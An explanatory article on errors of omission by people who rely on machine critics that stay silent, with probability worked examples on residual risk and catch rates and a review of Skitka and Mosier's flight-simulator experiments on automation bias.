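# Errors of omission when people rely on a machine critic that stays silent

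## Machine critics, silence and errors of omission

A machine critic, or critiquing system, is a computer program that examines a person's proposed solution and comments only where it finds a problem. The spelling checker is the most familiar example, and engineers have built others for anaesthesia, antibody identification, software development and kitchen layout. An error of omission here is a person's failure to act on a problem because the machine did not point it out. Research on these errors comes partly from the engineers who began building critics in the 1980s, and partly from psychologists who, from the 1990s on, studied pilots, students and doctors using automated aids that usually worked but occasionally missed something.

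For example, a doctor might use a hospital's prescribing software to order an antibiotic for a patient who already takes a blood thinner. Some antibiotics strengthen blood thinners enough to cause bleeding. The software checks the new drug against the patient's other drugs and displays a warning if it finds a dangerous pair. If it finds none, it displays nothing and the order goes through.

### What makes a program a critic

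Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, define critics by their inputs. A critic takes in both the problem statement and the user's own solution, and returns an account of what seems wrong with that solution. An expert system, the older kind of decision aid, takes in only the problem and returns its own solution. If the prescribing software read the patient's record and proposed an antibiotic for the doctor to accept or refuse, it would be an expert system.

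In a human-first arrangement, the person commits to an answer before seeing any machine output, while in a machine-first one the person sees the output before answering. Critics are human-first by design, but how much the person has committed to varies. Batch critics wait until the whole solution is finished, while incremental critics interrupt during the work. Silverman and Wenig also distinguish active critics, which run unasked, from passive ones, which the user has to invoke.

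Critics find faults in two ways. A differential critic generates its own solution, compares it with the user's and reports differences above some threshold. An analytical critic has no solution of its own and checks the user's work against rules about recognised faults. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, describes this ability to work from partial knowledge as a great strength of critics. JANUS, a critic for kitchen design, applies rules about the placing of units and is not meant to find every problem a kitchen could have. An analytical critic therefore stays silent about any fault its rules don't cover.

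A critic that works well is also usually silent. Irandoust quotes the view of Fischer and Mastaglio, two early builders of such systems, that a major challenge is "to keep them quiet most of the time", since a program that interrupts too often destroys the user's motivation. The doctor in the example might see a warning on a few orders a week and none on the rest.

### What a blank screen can mean

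After the doctor submits the order and nothing happens, any of four things may be true:

- The work is sound. This antibiotic does not affect the blood thinner, and there was nothing to warn about.
- The fault lies outside the critic's scope. The doctor typed ten times the right dose, and the software checks pairs of drugs but not doses.
- The critic erred. The pair is dangerous and the software has a rule for it, but the patient's record lists the blood thinner under a trade name that the software does not match to the drug.
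- The critic was not running. The link to the drug database is down, or the hospital has switched off this class of alert, or the critic is passive and the doctor did not invoke it.

A critic miss is a real fault that the critic doesn't warn about, and every item on the list except sound work can produce one. The doctor usually can't tell the items apart. A warning names two drugs that the doctor can look up, but silence gives the doctor nothing in particular to verify. Some software displays a line such as "no interactions found", which tells the doctor that the program ran but nothing about the dose or the trade name.

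The threshold in a differential critic makes the list slightly less clear-cut. Silverman and Wenig describe a component that isolates the differences between the two solutions and then selects the ones worth raising with the user. Such a critic can detect a discrepancy and still give no warning, because its designers set the threshold high to spare the user trivial complaints. The user never learns of the discrepancy, and if it mattered, the silence was an error.

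A critic's performance is described by its hit rate, the share of faulty cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases it flags. Designers can usually raise the hit rate only by raising the false-alarm rate too. When the critic stays silent, the probability of a fault depends on both rates and on how common faults are, and users seldom have the figures to calculate it.

### Omission and commission, reliance and compliance

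Two pairs of terms describe what users do with warnings and silences. The pair for errors comes from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies of automated aids. Omission errors happen when people fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Commission errors happen when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite other indications that contradict it. A doctor makes a commission error by withholding a safe antibiotic because of a mistaken alert when the evidence against the alert is on the same screen.

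In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) word the first definition a little differently. In their version, the decision-maker does not take appropriate action, despite non-automated indications of the problem, because the tool gave no prompt. This wording is better for critics because it covers both the doctor who never looks at the medication list and the doctor who looks, sees the blood thinner, feels a slight doubt, and lets the order stand because no alert appeared. It also makes clear that the evidence must be within the person's reach. If the patient's record omits the blood thinner, the doctor has been badly informed, which is a different failure.

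The second pair of terms, compliance and reliance, describes responses, whether or not they turn out to be mistakes. The distinction goes back to 2004, when Meyer drew it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. A decade later, *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defined compliance as the tendency to perform an action that an alert cues, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert comes. Both tendencies are sensible with a good critic, but they lead to mistakes when the critic is wrong. Alberdi and colleagues link this pair to the first by saying that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors.

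| | There is a real fault | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| The critic warns | Compliance is right | Undue compliance: commission error |
| The critic is silent | Reliance is undue: omission error | Reliance is right |

The lower row is harder to observe than the upper one. When a doctor cancels an order seconds after an alert, the alert very probably had something to do with it. When a doctor lets an order stand, the silence may be the reason, but the doctor may also have carefully checked the order again and found nothing wrong, or not thought about it at all. Alberdi and colleagues therefore use "reliance" only for inaction that results from the system's indication that things are in order, not for inaction that merely coincides with it.

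Automation bias and complacency are two names for what may cause these errors. Automation bias means using a machine's output as a substitute for searching for information and weighing it oneself. Both parts of this definition come from a remark by Skitka and her colleagues. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes their remark that automated cues seem to make people less likely either to seek out other diagnostic information or to process all the information they have. A doctor can fail in either way, by skipping the medication list or by seeing the blood thinner on it and letting it pass. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define the bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and they report that it persists with newer AI tools. Their definition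 fits commission errors better, and it covers omission errors only if we assume that users treat a blank screen as an output.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less carefully than the task requires. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) ties it to situations in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It also describes automation bias as a source of both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. Before the review, researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately.

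Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because using it blames the operator when the cause may lie in the tool or in reasonable learning. Someone who has worked for a year with a sensitive alerting tool has correctly learned that no prompt usually means no target. Searching less hard when no prompt appears is then a fair response to experience, but it leads to an omission error when the tool misses a target. They also describe a mechanism that doesn't depend on trust in the tool. An organisation can handle only so many alarms, so if the tool adds some, operators may need stronger evidence before raising an alarm unprompted, to keep the total manageable. A doctor who already telephones the pharmacist about every alert may stop telephoning about private doubts. The objection to "complacency" has force, because "less than the task calls for" presupposes a standard for how much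 checking is right, and nobody can set that standard without knowing how good the tool is and what else the person has to do.

### Why the count needs an unaided baseline

People also miss errors when they work without a machine, so the silence of a machine critic may not explain every error they miss while using one. Suppose that 100 doctors each enter the same dangerous order, the software stays silent, and 40 of them let the order stand. If 38 of 100 comparable doctors would have let it stand with no software installed, the silence accounts for roughly two of the failures; if only 10 would have, it accounts for about 30. The unaided baseline is how well people do on the same cases with no machine, and omission errors in the strict sense are the failures in excess of that baseline. This comparison applies only to rates, because no one can establish what a particular doctor would have done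 without the software.

The cases have to be the same because the faults a critic misses may be obscure interactions that doctors also tend to miss. Comparing performance on those with performance on ordinary faults would blame the software for errors caused by the difficulty of the case. In her first study, Skitka wanted to know whether omission errors were more than the lapses of vigilance that also occur without automation, so she gave the same events to people with and without an automated monitoring aid. She noted that commission errors allow no such comparison, because people without an aid have no mistaken directive to follow. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applied the same logic to the doctor's situation. It compared orders on which the software failed to alert with a control condition without software, and found more undetected errors where the alerts were missing.

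A critic with a high hit rate can reduce the total number of bad prescriptions and still cause some that would not have happened without it, in the cases it misses. Alberdi and colleagues describe this as a possible transfer of risk from some patients to others. Whether this transfer is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed cases are.

### Whether acting first protects the person

The human-first order was originally meant to respect doctors' authority and spare them annoyance. ONCOCIN, a clinical consultation system, at first proposed treatment plans itself. Its designers, Langlotz and Shortliffe, reported that doctors disliked having to override it, often over slight differences. They therefore let the doctor enter a plan first, and the program commented only when that plan differed significantly from its own.

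Irandoust says that an adviser leaves the user with the awkward job of monitoring a machine that is supposed to be more competent than the user. With a critic, the person has to solve the problem unaided, which means reading the record, choosing the drug and forming some idea of the risks. If the critic then misses a fault, the person may already have caught it. Irandoust suggests that because the critic does not take over responsibility for the problem, "the user stays in charge and vigilant", and offers this as the probable explanation of an experiment on antibody identification by Guerlain and colleagues. In that experiment, users of a critic did better than users of an automated system on a case beyond the computer's competence. The explanation is a conjecture, because the result does not by itself show that vigilance was the cause. The argument also assumes that the person is able to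 solve the problem. Silverman and Wenig recommend critics for users who can generate their own solutions, and a junior doctor who does not know that the two drugs interact gains no protection from having chosen first.

However, the lapse may merely move, for example to the first attempt. The doctor, knowing that the software will check the order, may choose faster and look up less. Alberdi and colleagues accept that the mere availability of a tool can have this effect, which they compare to social loafing, the tendency of people in a group to leave effort to the others.

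Another is the moment after the critic has stayed silent. By then the doctor has an answer and some stake in it, and the silence seems to confirm the answer. Irandoust cites research by Klaczynski and colleagues in which people took in information that supported their beliefs with little scrutiny and analysed threatening information at length. If that holds here, the doctor will think further after a warning but stop after a silence, and may skip a second look they would have taken without the software. Worse, the doctor may abandon a correct doubt. Breast screening with computer prompts has a rule against this. A reader who has decided to recall a patient before seeing the prompts must not reverse the decision because no prompt appeared.

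Procedures that enforce the human-first order may fail for the same reasons. Alberdi and colleagues consider a designer who requires users to record a provisional decision before they see any prompts. This should help if the problem is that users search less when there are no prompts. It does nothing if users have raised their threshold for acting without a prompt, and it could make matters worse by adding to the time pressure on their search.

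Experiments can test the disputed claim that acting first keeps people thinking. If it does, people who expect a critic should give first answers as good as those of people who expect none, and people whose critic stayed silent should correct their own remaining errors as often as people who worked without a critic. Worse first answers would suggest that complacency sets in before the critic's turn, and fewer later corrections would suggest that it sets in afterward.

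## What the absence of a warning tells a user, in probabilities

To estimate how likely a plan is to be faulty when the critic gives no warning, a user needs the fault rate p (the share of plans that contain a fault when the critic receives them), the critic's hit rate h, and its false-alarm rate f.

### The risk that remains after silence

A plan may pass without a warning because it is faulty and the critic missed the fault, which happens with probability p(1 − h). It may also pass because it is sound and the critic raised no false alarm, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a fault after silence as the probability of a missed fault divided by the total probability of silence:

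P(fault given silence) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 treatment plans, 100 of them faulty, and a critic with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks them all. It flags 80 of the faulty plans and stays silent on 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound plans and stays silent on 855. Of the 875 plans it doesn't flag, 20 are faulty, or 2.3%. Silence is therefore real evidence that a plan is sound, since it lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 2.3%. The strength of that evidence depends on the fault rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, some of which matter much more than others.

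| Change to the example | Silences | Faulty plans among them | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Fault rate 1% | about 943 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Fault rate 30% | 725 | 60 | 8.3% |
| Hit rate 95% | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |
| False-alarm rate 20% | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Half of all faults outside the critic's scope | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
| Critic not running one time in ten | about 888 | 28 | 3.2% |

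The false-alarm rate hardly affects the risk that remains after silence, because quadrupling it removes only 135 sound plans from the 875 that draw no warning. The fault rate matters a great deal. When a doctor errs in three plans out of ten, a plan that draws no warning still has an 8.3% risk of a fault, nearly as high as the risk in an average colleague's plan before any check. The hit rate has to cover every kind of fault that matters to the user. If a vendor measured 80% on dangerous drug pairs alone, and half of the real faults are wrong doses that the critic misses, the true hit rate is 40% and the risk after silence almost triples.

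### When a critic leaves its user worse off

The critic can still do damage if users check less because they have it. Let c be the unaided catch rate, the share of faulty plans that a user would put right with no machine, and let c′ be the catch rate after silence, the share of the critic's misses that the user still catches. Assume for now that the user heeds every true warning. Without the critic, a share 1 − c of the faulty plans goes through. With it, a fault goes through only if the critic misses it and the user then misses it too. The critic does net harm when

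(1 − h)(1 − c′) > 1 − c

which is the same as c′ < (c − h)/(1 − h).

A careful doctor who catches 95% of faults unaided lets five of the 100 faulty plans through. The critic with the 80% hit rate leaves 20 faults for this doctor to find. If the doctor still catches 95% of them, only one gets through. If the doctor catches 75% of them, five get through, the same number as without the critic. Below 75%, the doctor would have done better without the critic.

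A doctor who catches only 60% of faulty plans unaided lets 40 out of 100 through. With the critic, this doctor could stop checking altogether and still let through only 20, so no fall in vigilance can make the critic harmful overall. The critic can be harmful overall only when a doctor's unaided catch rate is higher than the critic's hit rate.

If the faults the critic misses are no harder to spot than the others, the doctor who catches 60% of faults alone would have caught 12 of the 20 it missed. If this doctor doesn't look, those 12 are omission errors in the strict sense, even though the total number of bad plans has halved.

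Two of the assumptions make the critic look better than it is. One is that the user heeds every true warning. Since 45 of the 125 warnings are false, the user is likely to dismiss some. If the careful doctor wrongly dismisses one in ten of the 80 true warnings, eight faults go through. That is more than the five that go through without the software, even if the doctor catches every fault the critic didn't flag.

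The calculation also assumes that the fault rate stays at 10%. A person who expects a critic to check the plan may write it with less care. If the careful doctor's fault rate rises to 15%, the critic misses 30 faults, and the doctor has to catch 25 of them, or 83%, to match the five bad plans that result from unaided work. Having the person act first doesn't prevent this, because the lapse occurs while they are acting.

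### When person and critic miss the same faults

The careful doctor catches 19 of the critic's 20 misses only if those faults are no harder to see than the rest. Obscure drug interactions, for example, may well be harder.

In the extreme case, all five faults that the careful doctor would miss alone are among the 20 that the critic misses. The doctor, working exactly as before, now catches 15 of the 20, or 75%, which is the break-even rate. The rate can't fall below this, because a user whose behaviour has not changed cannot miss more faults among those the critic missed than that user misses in total. Shared blind spots can therefore make a critic useless to a careful user, but not harmful by themselves. If the catch rate in an experiment is below break-even, with the fault rate unchanged and the true warnings heeded, people must be checking differently because the critic is there.

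The margin is smaller when the doctor and the critic tend to miss the same errors. If three of the doctor's five misses are among the critic's 20, the doctor initially catches 85% of those 20, and a ten-point drop from reduced vigilance is enough to cancel the critic's benefit.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated this overlap as a reliability engineer treats two redundant components. They were studying software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Their formula for the chance that both parties overlook a fault is

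P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance term measures whether the cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. It is zero if the difficulties are unrelated. In the extreme example above, the chance that both miss is 5%, the product of their separate miss rates is 20% × 5% = 1%, and the covariance is the difference, four percentage points. A designer should want a negative covariance. Strigini and colleagues note that a program especially good at the cancers that readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most of the others.

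The formula describes the human-first procedure that the software's designers intended, in which the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the software's marks and reviews the judgement. If readers follow that procedure, the software's silence cannot hurt, because they keep everything they noticed on their own. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would follow it. Nothing in the set-up stops a reader from weighing films and marks together, perhaps unconsciously. Nobody can observe where detecting a feature ends and classifying it begins, and readers may work differently because the software is present.

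They therefore replaced the formula with one that allows any influence of the machine on the person. For each class of cases, it uses the probability that the reader fails when the machine has succeeded and the probability that the reader fails when the machine has failed. They illustrated it with invented but realistic figures for patients who have cancer:

| Class of case | Share in practice | Machine misses | Reader fails if machine marked the cancer | Reader fails if machine missed it |
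|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

When easy and difficult cases are pooled, readers fail on 46% of the cancers the machine missed and 16% of those it marked. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the cases rather than the machine's silence, since difficult cases make up 39% of the cancers it missed and only 7% of those it marked. Among the easy cases, the gap is four percentage points.

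Strigini and colleagues warn that the 50-point gap among difficult cases may not mean that the machine strongly influences the reader. The class could mix cases that both tend to get right with cases that both tend to get wrong, which could produce the gap even if the reader ignored the machine completely. Dividing the cases into finer classes helps to distinguish these explanations, as does measuring how the reader performs without the machine.

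In this example, designers would prevent more failures by improving the machine on difficult cases, even though only one case in ten is difficult. Cutting its miss rate tenfold on those cases lowers the overall failure rate from 18.9% to 17.1%, while the same improvement on easy cases lowers it only to 18.7%. These figures assume that readers keep reacting to the marks as before. Readers might become less attentive as the tool improves, though Strigini and colleagues think misses could be too rare for them to notice the improvement.

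### Reliance as a shift of threshold

Signal detection theory explains why c′ would fall even in a sensible user. Evidence of a fault comes in degrees. Faulty plans look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two overlap, so the person has to intervene whenever suspicion passes some threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but also produces more needless interventions. The theory measures this threshold, or bias, separately from accuracy, and it applies equally to a person, a machine, or the two together (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*).

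The best threshold depends on how likely a fault was beforehand and on what each kind of mistake costs. The person should intervene when the evidence favours a fault by more than

(odds that the plan is sound) × (cost of a needless intervention / cost of a missed fault)

Suppose that a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a needless call to the pharmacist. Without the critic, the odds that a plan is sound are 9 to 1, so the threshold for calling is 9/20, or 0.45. The doctor should call even when the evidence is about twice as typical of a sound plan as of a faulty one. After silence, the odds are 855 to 20, or about 43 to 1, and the threshold rises to 2.1, so a call is worthwhile only when the evidence is about twice as typical of a faulty plan as of a sound one. After a warning, the threshold falls to 0.03.

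These thresholds translate into catch rates if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty plans, with averages two standard deviations apart, and if the critic's misses look like any other fault. Unaided, the doctor catches 92% of faults and makes 247 needless calls per 1,000 plans. When the critic stays silent, the same doctor, still behaving optimally, catches only 73% of the remaining faults. Across all 1,000 plans, including those the critic flagged, the doctor lets between five and six faulty plans through instead of eight and makes 107 needless calls instead of 247, so the critic helps overall. But the doctor misses about five of the 20 faults on which the critic stayed silent, compared with one or two unaided, so even optimal use of the critic causes three or four omission errors.

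Meyer used these terms to analyse how users should respond to warnings, and his 2004 paper used the example of a cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can stop an engine. In theory, a user's willingness to act on a warning should depend only on how often warnings are right, and their willingness to do nothing after silence only on how often silences are right. In the hospital example, warnings are right 64% of the time and silences 97.7% of the time.

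Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, measured reliance as how far the threshold rises above its unaided level when the machine indicates that all is well. On their scale, the doctor's reliance above is 0.78. Sixty students looked for a digit in blurred images, sometimes after a red or green cue and sometimes without one. In two of the groups the green cue was right 90% of the time, so in theory both should have relied on it equally. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time did rely on it, but the group whose red cues were right 75% of the time showed no reliance at all, which suggests that false warnings had reduced their confidence in the green cue. The size of the effect may not carry over to critics, because the cue came before the image and a green light is more explicit than a blank screen.

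The machine also has a threshold, and Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, asked where the designer should set it. They modelled an operator and an alarm as two detectors that receive noisy, partly correlated information about the same process. Designers usually pick the setting that gives the best combination of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best one for the operator and alarm together, and that designers can make large gains by allowing for the operator's workload.

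This could happen with the hospital's critic. Lowering its threshold without improving its ability to tell good plans from bad might raise the hit rate from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. A plan that draws no warning would then have only a 0.7% chance of being faulty. But the doctors would face 275 warnings instead of 125, and only 35% of them would be right. If the extra load led them to dismiss one true warning in ten, nine or ten faults would get through that way. At the old setting, doctors who heeded every warning and caught 75% of the faults the critic missed let five through.

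### How a silent tool leads people to miss things

Alberdi and colleagues graphed the possible causes of omission errors, with arrows from features of the tool, the user and the case to the user's rate of misses. Any one cause may be enough, and several can act together. Alberdi and colleagues call the graph incomplete and describe its three final steps as plausible conjectures.

- **Reduced search.** The user does not look at all the data, or stops looking for signs of trouble too early.
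- **A raised threshold.** The user sees the sign but wants stronger evidence than before to act on it without a prompt.
- **Withdrawing a finding.** The user has already judged that something is wrong, and drops the finding because the tool did not mark it.

Users who correctly learn that the tool seldom misses anything can respond by searching less and raising their threshold for an alarm. Wanting to limit the total number of alarms can then push that threshold higher than the evidence justifies.

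Alberdi and colleagues describe a breast-screening reader who sees a moderately suspicious feature. Working alone, this reader might recall the patient to be safe. With the tool, the reader provisionally decides against a recall and waits to see whether a prompt appears. The reader has formally decided before the tool, but in practice has left the borderline decision to it, and the patient is not recalled if no prompt appears.

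Withdrawing a finding is easier to detect than a raised threshold, because a log of provisional decisions would show it and users know that they have changed their minds. Users can only withdraw a finding they have already made, so having them judge before the machine does creates the opportunity to withdraw, though it also discourages them from searching less.

Trust in the tool explains only some of these routes. In their own breast-screening study, the effects occurred even though readers said they mistrusted the software. One route starts when a designer raises the hit rate, which also produces more false prompts. Users use up time and attention working out why each one is there, which leaves less for their own search, and they may miss faults they would otherwise have found. They can even do worse on cases where the tool was right. If a correct prompt sits among several obviously wrong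 ones, the user may conclude that the prompts on this case mean nothing and pass over the correct one. In the arithmetic above, this is a dismissed true warning, and it hurts careful users most.

People may also rely on a tool whose reliability they doubt when a case is very uncertain and they have no better source of information. Reading the tool's output takes time, however good the tool is. Training users to be more sceptical would do little about any of these problems, because the users did not trust the tool in the first place.

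### Is it a mistake to rely on silence?

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected earlier than Alberdi and colleagues that the word "complacency" blames the operator. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a 2000 paper in which he and Inagaki called such blame undesirable. Wickens and Dixon went further and described dependence as a choice. In their account, operators know the aid is imperfect but rely on it anyway to save mental effort for other tasks, particularly when the workload is high.

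Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, defend the opposite view for some cases. In what they call weak automation bias, users follow a system's cues, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible evidence to the contrary. They consider this plausibly negligent. In strong automation bias, users know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. They consider this unwarranted deference that interferes with users' duty to exercise their own judgement. They allow that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias at all.

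Whether a plan is worth checking after the critic stays silent depends on how long the check takes and what else the doctor could do with that time. A doctor who checks all 1,000 plans unaided at a 95% catch rate finds 95 faults, about one for every 11 checks. If the critic reviews the plans first, the same doctor would check the 875 silent plans and find 19 faults, one for every 46 checks. At two minutes per check, finding a fault takes about an hour and a half instead of 21 minutes, and skipping the checks frees 29 hours. For trivial faults, Wickens and Dixon's operator is right to spend the time on something else. For a fault that could cause a serious bleed, an hour and a half is worth spending unless the doctor's other work would prevent something worse. If the evidence is readily accessible, as Jovchevski and colleagues require, a check might take five seconds and a fault less than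 four minutes to find, so skipping the check to save time would be hard to justify.

A doctor who finds a fault may withdraw the finding when the critic stays silent. Suppose that the doctor's own check catches 95% of faults and wrongly finds one in 10% of sound plans. Without a critic, a finding is correct 51% of the time. After silence, the doctor has 19 true findings and about 86 false ones, so a finding is correct only 18% of the time. The doctor is right to become less confident, but should still act on the finding whenever missing a fault is more than about 4.5 times as bad as intervening needlessly. Most doctors would consider a dangerous prescription far more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless telephone call, so dropping the finding would be a mistake there. An author who let a doubtful spelling stand could reasonably defend the decision.

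Not checking when the critic is silent can also be sensible for one person and harmful for another. If the 95% doctor stops checking after silences, the number of bad plans that get through rises from five to 20, but if the 60% doctor does the same, it falls from 40 to 20. An observer who saw only that both had stopped checking could not tell which had made a mistake.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by calculating how often operators in a multi-task flight simulation should look at the automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but improved over time, a pattern the paper argues complacency would not produce. In the model, the best rate of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. That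 conflicts with the arithmetic here, in which a better critic justifies fewer checks, so the paper's conclusion about complacency probably depends on how the model sets its costs.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people often rely on aids too little. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students in all four groups would have told targets from non-targets better by always following the cue. Earlier studies had found that aided participants fell well short of the best possible performance. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, then tested aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, and the two better aids improved performance. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people used a good aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other, and concluded that people were strongly under-using the aid. These results are evidence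 against the idea that people generally trust machines too much. They don't rule out omission errors, because a user who gives an aid too little weight on average may still give it too much on the few cases that it misses. The aids in these experiments also gave a judgement on every trial, so the results are weaker evidence about how people respond when an aid stays silent.

The argument that reliance is reasonable learning has a weakness, because users can learn how far to trust a silence only by finding out which silences were wrong. In the hospital example, one in 44 plans that draw no warning is faulty, or about one in 470 if only 1% of all plans contain a fault. A doctor who checks these plans will occasionally find a fault and can adjust. A doctor who has stopped checking will discover a miss only if a patient is harmed and somebody traces the harm to the plan, so this doctor's experience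 will be much the same whether the critic catches 80% of faults or 99%.

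## The flight-simulator experiments of Mosier and Skitka

Whether a critic helps or harms depends largely on how much its user's catch rate falls when it gives no warning. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center and San Francisco State University, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied this drop in simulated cockpits during the 1990s. They gave pilots and students automated aids that usually worked but were set to fail a few times per session, either by giving no prompt or by giving a wrong one.

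### Pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published their study of professional pilots in 1998. The pilots all flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and they could make both omission and commission errors during the simulated flights. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the displays were very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

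The best-known event in these flights tested for errors of commission. The alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

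Many pilots also misremembered what they had seen. When explaining their decision, they recalled several indicators that had confirmed the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and takes it as a sign that experience can work against pilots by leading them to see what they expect. The false memories don't by themselves show that novices would do better, since everyone in these studies was a pilot, but they cast doubt on what people say about their own checking. For example, a doctor may sincerely but wrongly say that she looked over the medication list after the software stayed silent.

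The study of pilots could not show how many errors the automation had caused, because it had no group flying the same events without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate simulation, by other researchers, that made such a comparison. In it, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state. That result also concerns errors of commission, and the comparison for omission errors came from students.

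### The student experiment

Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, which took most of their attention, while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the matching button. When three gauges went red together, they had to press a reset button. When their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, they had to press one of two radio buttons, depending on the waypoint's colour. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes and faced 100 of these events in all.

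Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid prompted correctly on 88 events, recommended the wrong response on six, and gave no prompt on six. The other students faced the same 100 events without an aid. On the six unannounced events, any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button.

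The aided students missed 2.44 of those six events on average, and the unaided students missed 0.18. So the catch rate was 59% with a silent aid and 97% with no aid at all. More than nine-tenths of the aided students' misses were therefore omission errors in the strict sense. Skitka's other averages make it possible to break the whole session down by what the aid did:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, aided group | Correct, unaided group |
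|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Recommended the wrong response | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The two figures in the third row come from subtraction. The aided group's figure comes from its average of 3.92 commission errors, and the unaided group's is what remains of its total. The unaided group's perfect score is suspicious, because those students handled only 82% of ordinary events. The scoring probably credited them with all six events for not following a directive they never received. If so, the aid's overall advantage was slightly larger than the five points Skitka reports.

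In this experiment the aid did more good than harm. Compared with unaided students, its users got about 11 more events right where its prompt was correct, but about two fewer where it was silent and four fewer where it was wrong. The arithmetic in the previous section would predict a net gain, since a student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, and unaided students scored about 84. At the same catch rates, and with failures split evenly between silence and wrong advice, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

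The unaided students may have scored so much higher on the six unannounced events (97%) than on the ordinary ones because the scoring was lenient and accepted a wrong button. The experimenters applied the same rule to both groups, so the gap between 59% and 97% is still valid. But it measures how often students noticed the events, and the gap in correct handling could have been somewhat different.

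### Three discrepancies in the published record

The aided students caught about 59% of the unannounced events, not the 65% that Skitka's report states and its catalogue abstract repeats. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, and their three scores in the table above add up to 88.67 only if they caught 3.56. Aviation Today's account of the later journal article gives a matching miss rate of about 41%. The 65% probably comes from the commission results, where students followed the aid's wrong recommendation 65% of the time.

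Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without automation "out-performed" those with an aid on a monitoring task. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group did better. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think the aid made people worse at the task overall.

The third discrepancy matters more for explaining omission errors. After the session, the aided students estimated how often the aid had missed an event and how often it had recommended something inappropriate. Both estimates correlated negatively with omission errors, at −0.32 and −0.35. As labelled, these figures mean that students who gave higher estimates of the aid's failures missed fewer events. In the text, Skitka concludes the opposite, that the students who found the aid most reliable were the least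 likely to err, and she calls the results "somewhat contradictory". The table's version is easier to believe, because students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors. It would be odd if belief in the aid's accuracy went with more errors while belief in its reliability went with fewer.

### Why the aided students missed events

The students' estimates of the aid's reliability don't fit well with the idea that they missed events because they trusted it too much. On average they believed that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, yet they missed two in five of the events it didn't announce. These estimates came at the end, however, and may reflect failures that the students only noticed as the session went on.

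Skitka favours a different explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less obliged to do it themselves. Students reported on a questionnaire whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Agreement correlated with omission errors at 0.44 and with commission errors at 0.66.

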